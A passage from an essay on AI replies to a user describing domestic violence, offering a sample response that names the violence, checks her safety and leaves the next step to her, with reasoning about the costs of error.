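A better reply might be, "He pushed you against a wall. That is violence, and you are not to blame for it. Are you safe right now? If he goes through your phone, he may be able to read this conversation. I can help you find a confidential service that supports people in your situation, if it's safe to look." This reply judges the act she described without diagnosing the man, gives her safety information, and leaves the next step to her.

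It also openly rejects part of her account, so it does poorly on the test of source, but the consequences of a mistake justify this. If she has misdescribed what happened, the AI has asked an unnecessary question about her safety and offered help she does not need. If her description is accurate and the AI softens it, she may stay within reach of someone who will hurt her again. This reasoning draws on work with victims and violent men, not on trials of AI replies, so specialists in domestic violence should test the wording before anyone relies on it. If the user still insists that she provoked him, the AI should not argue at length or make its help depend on her agreement, but it should not take back what it said about the violence.
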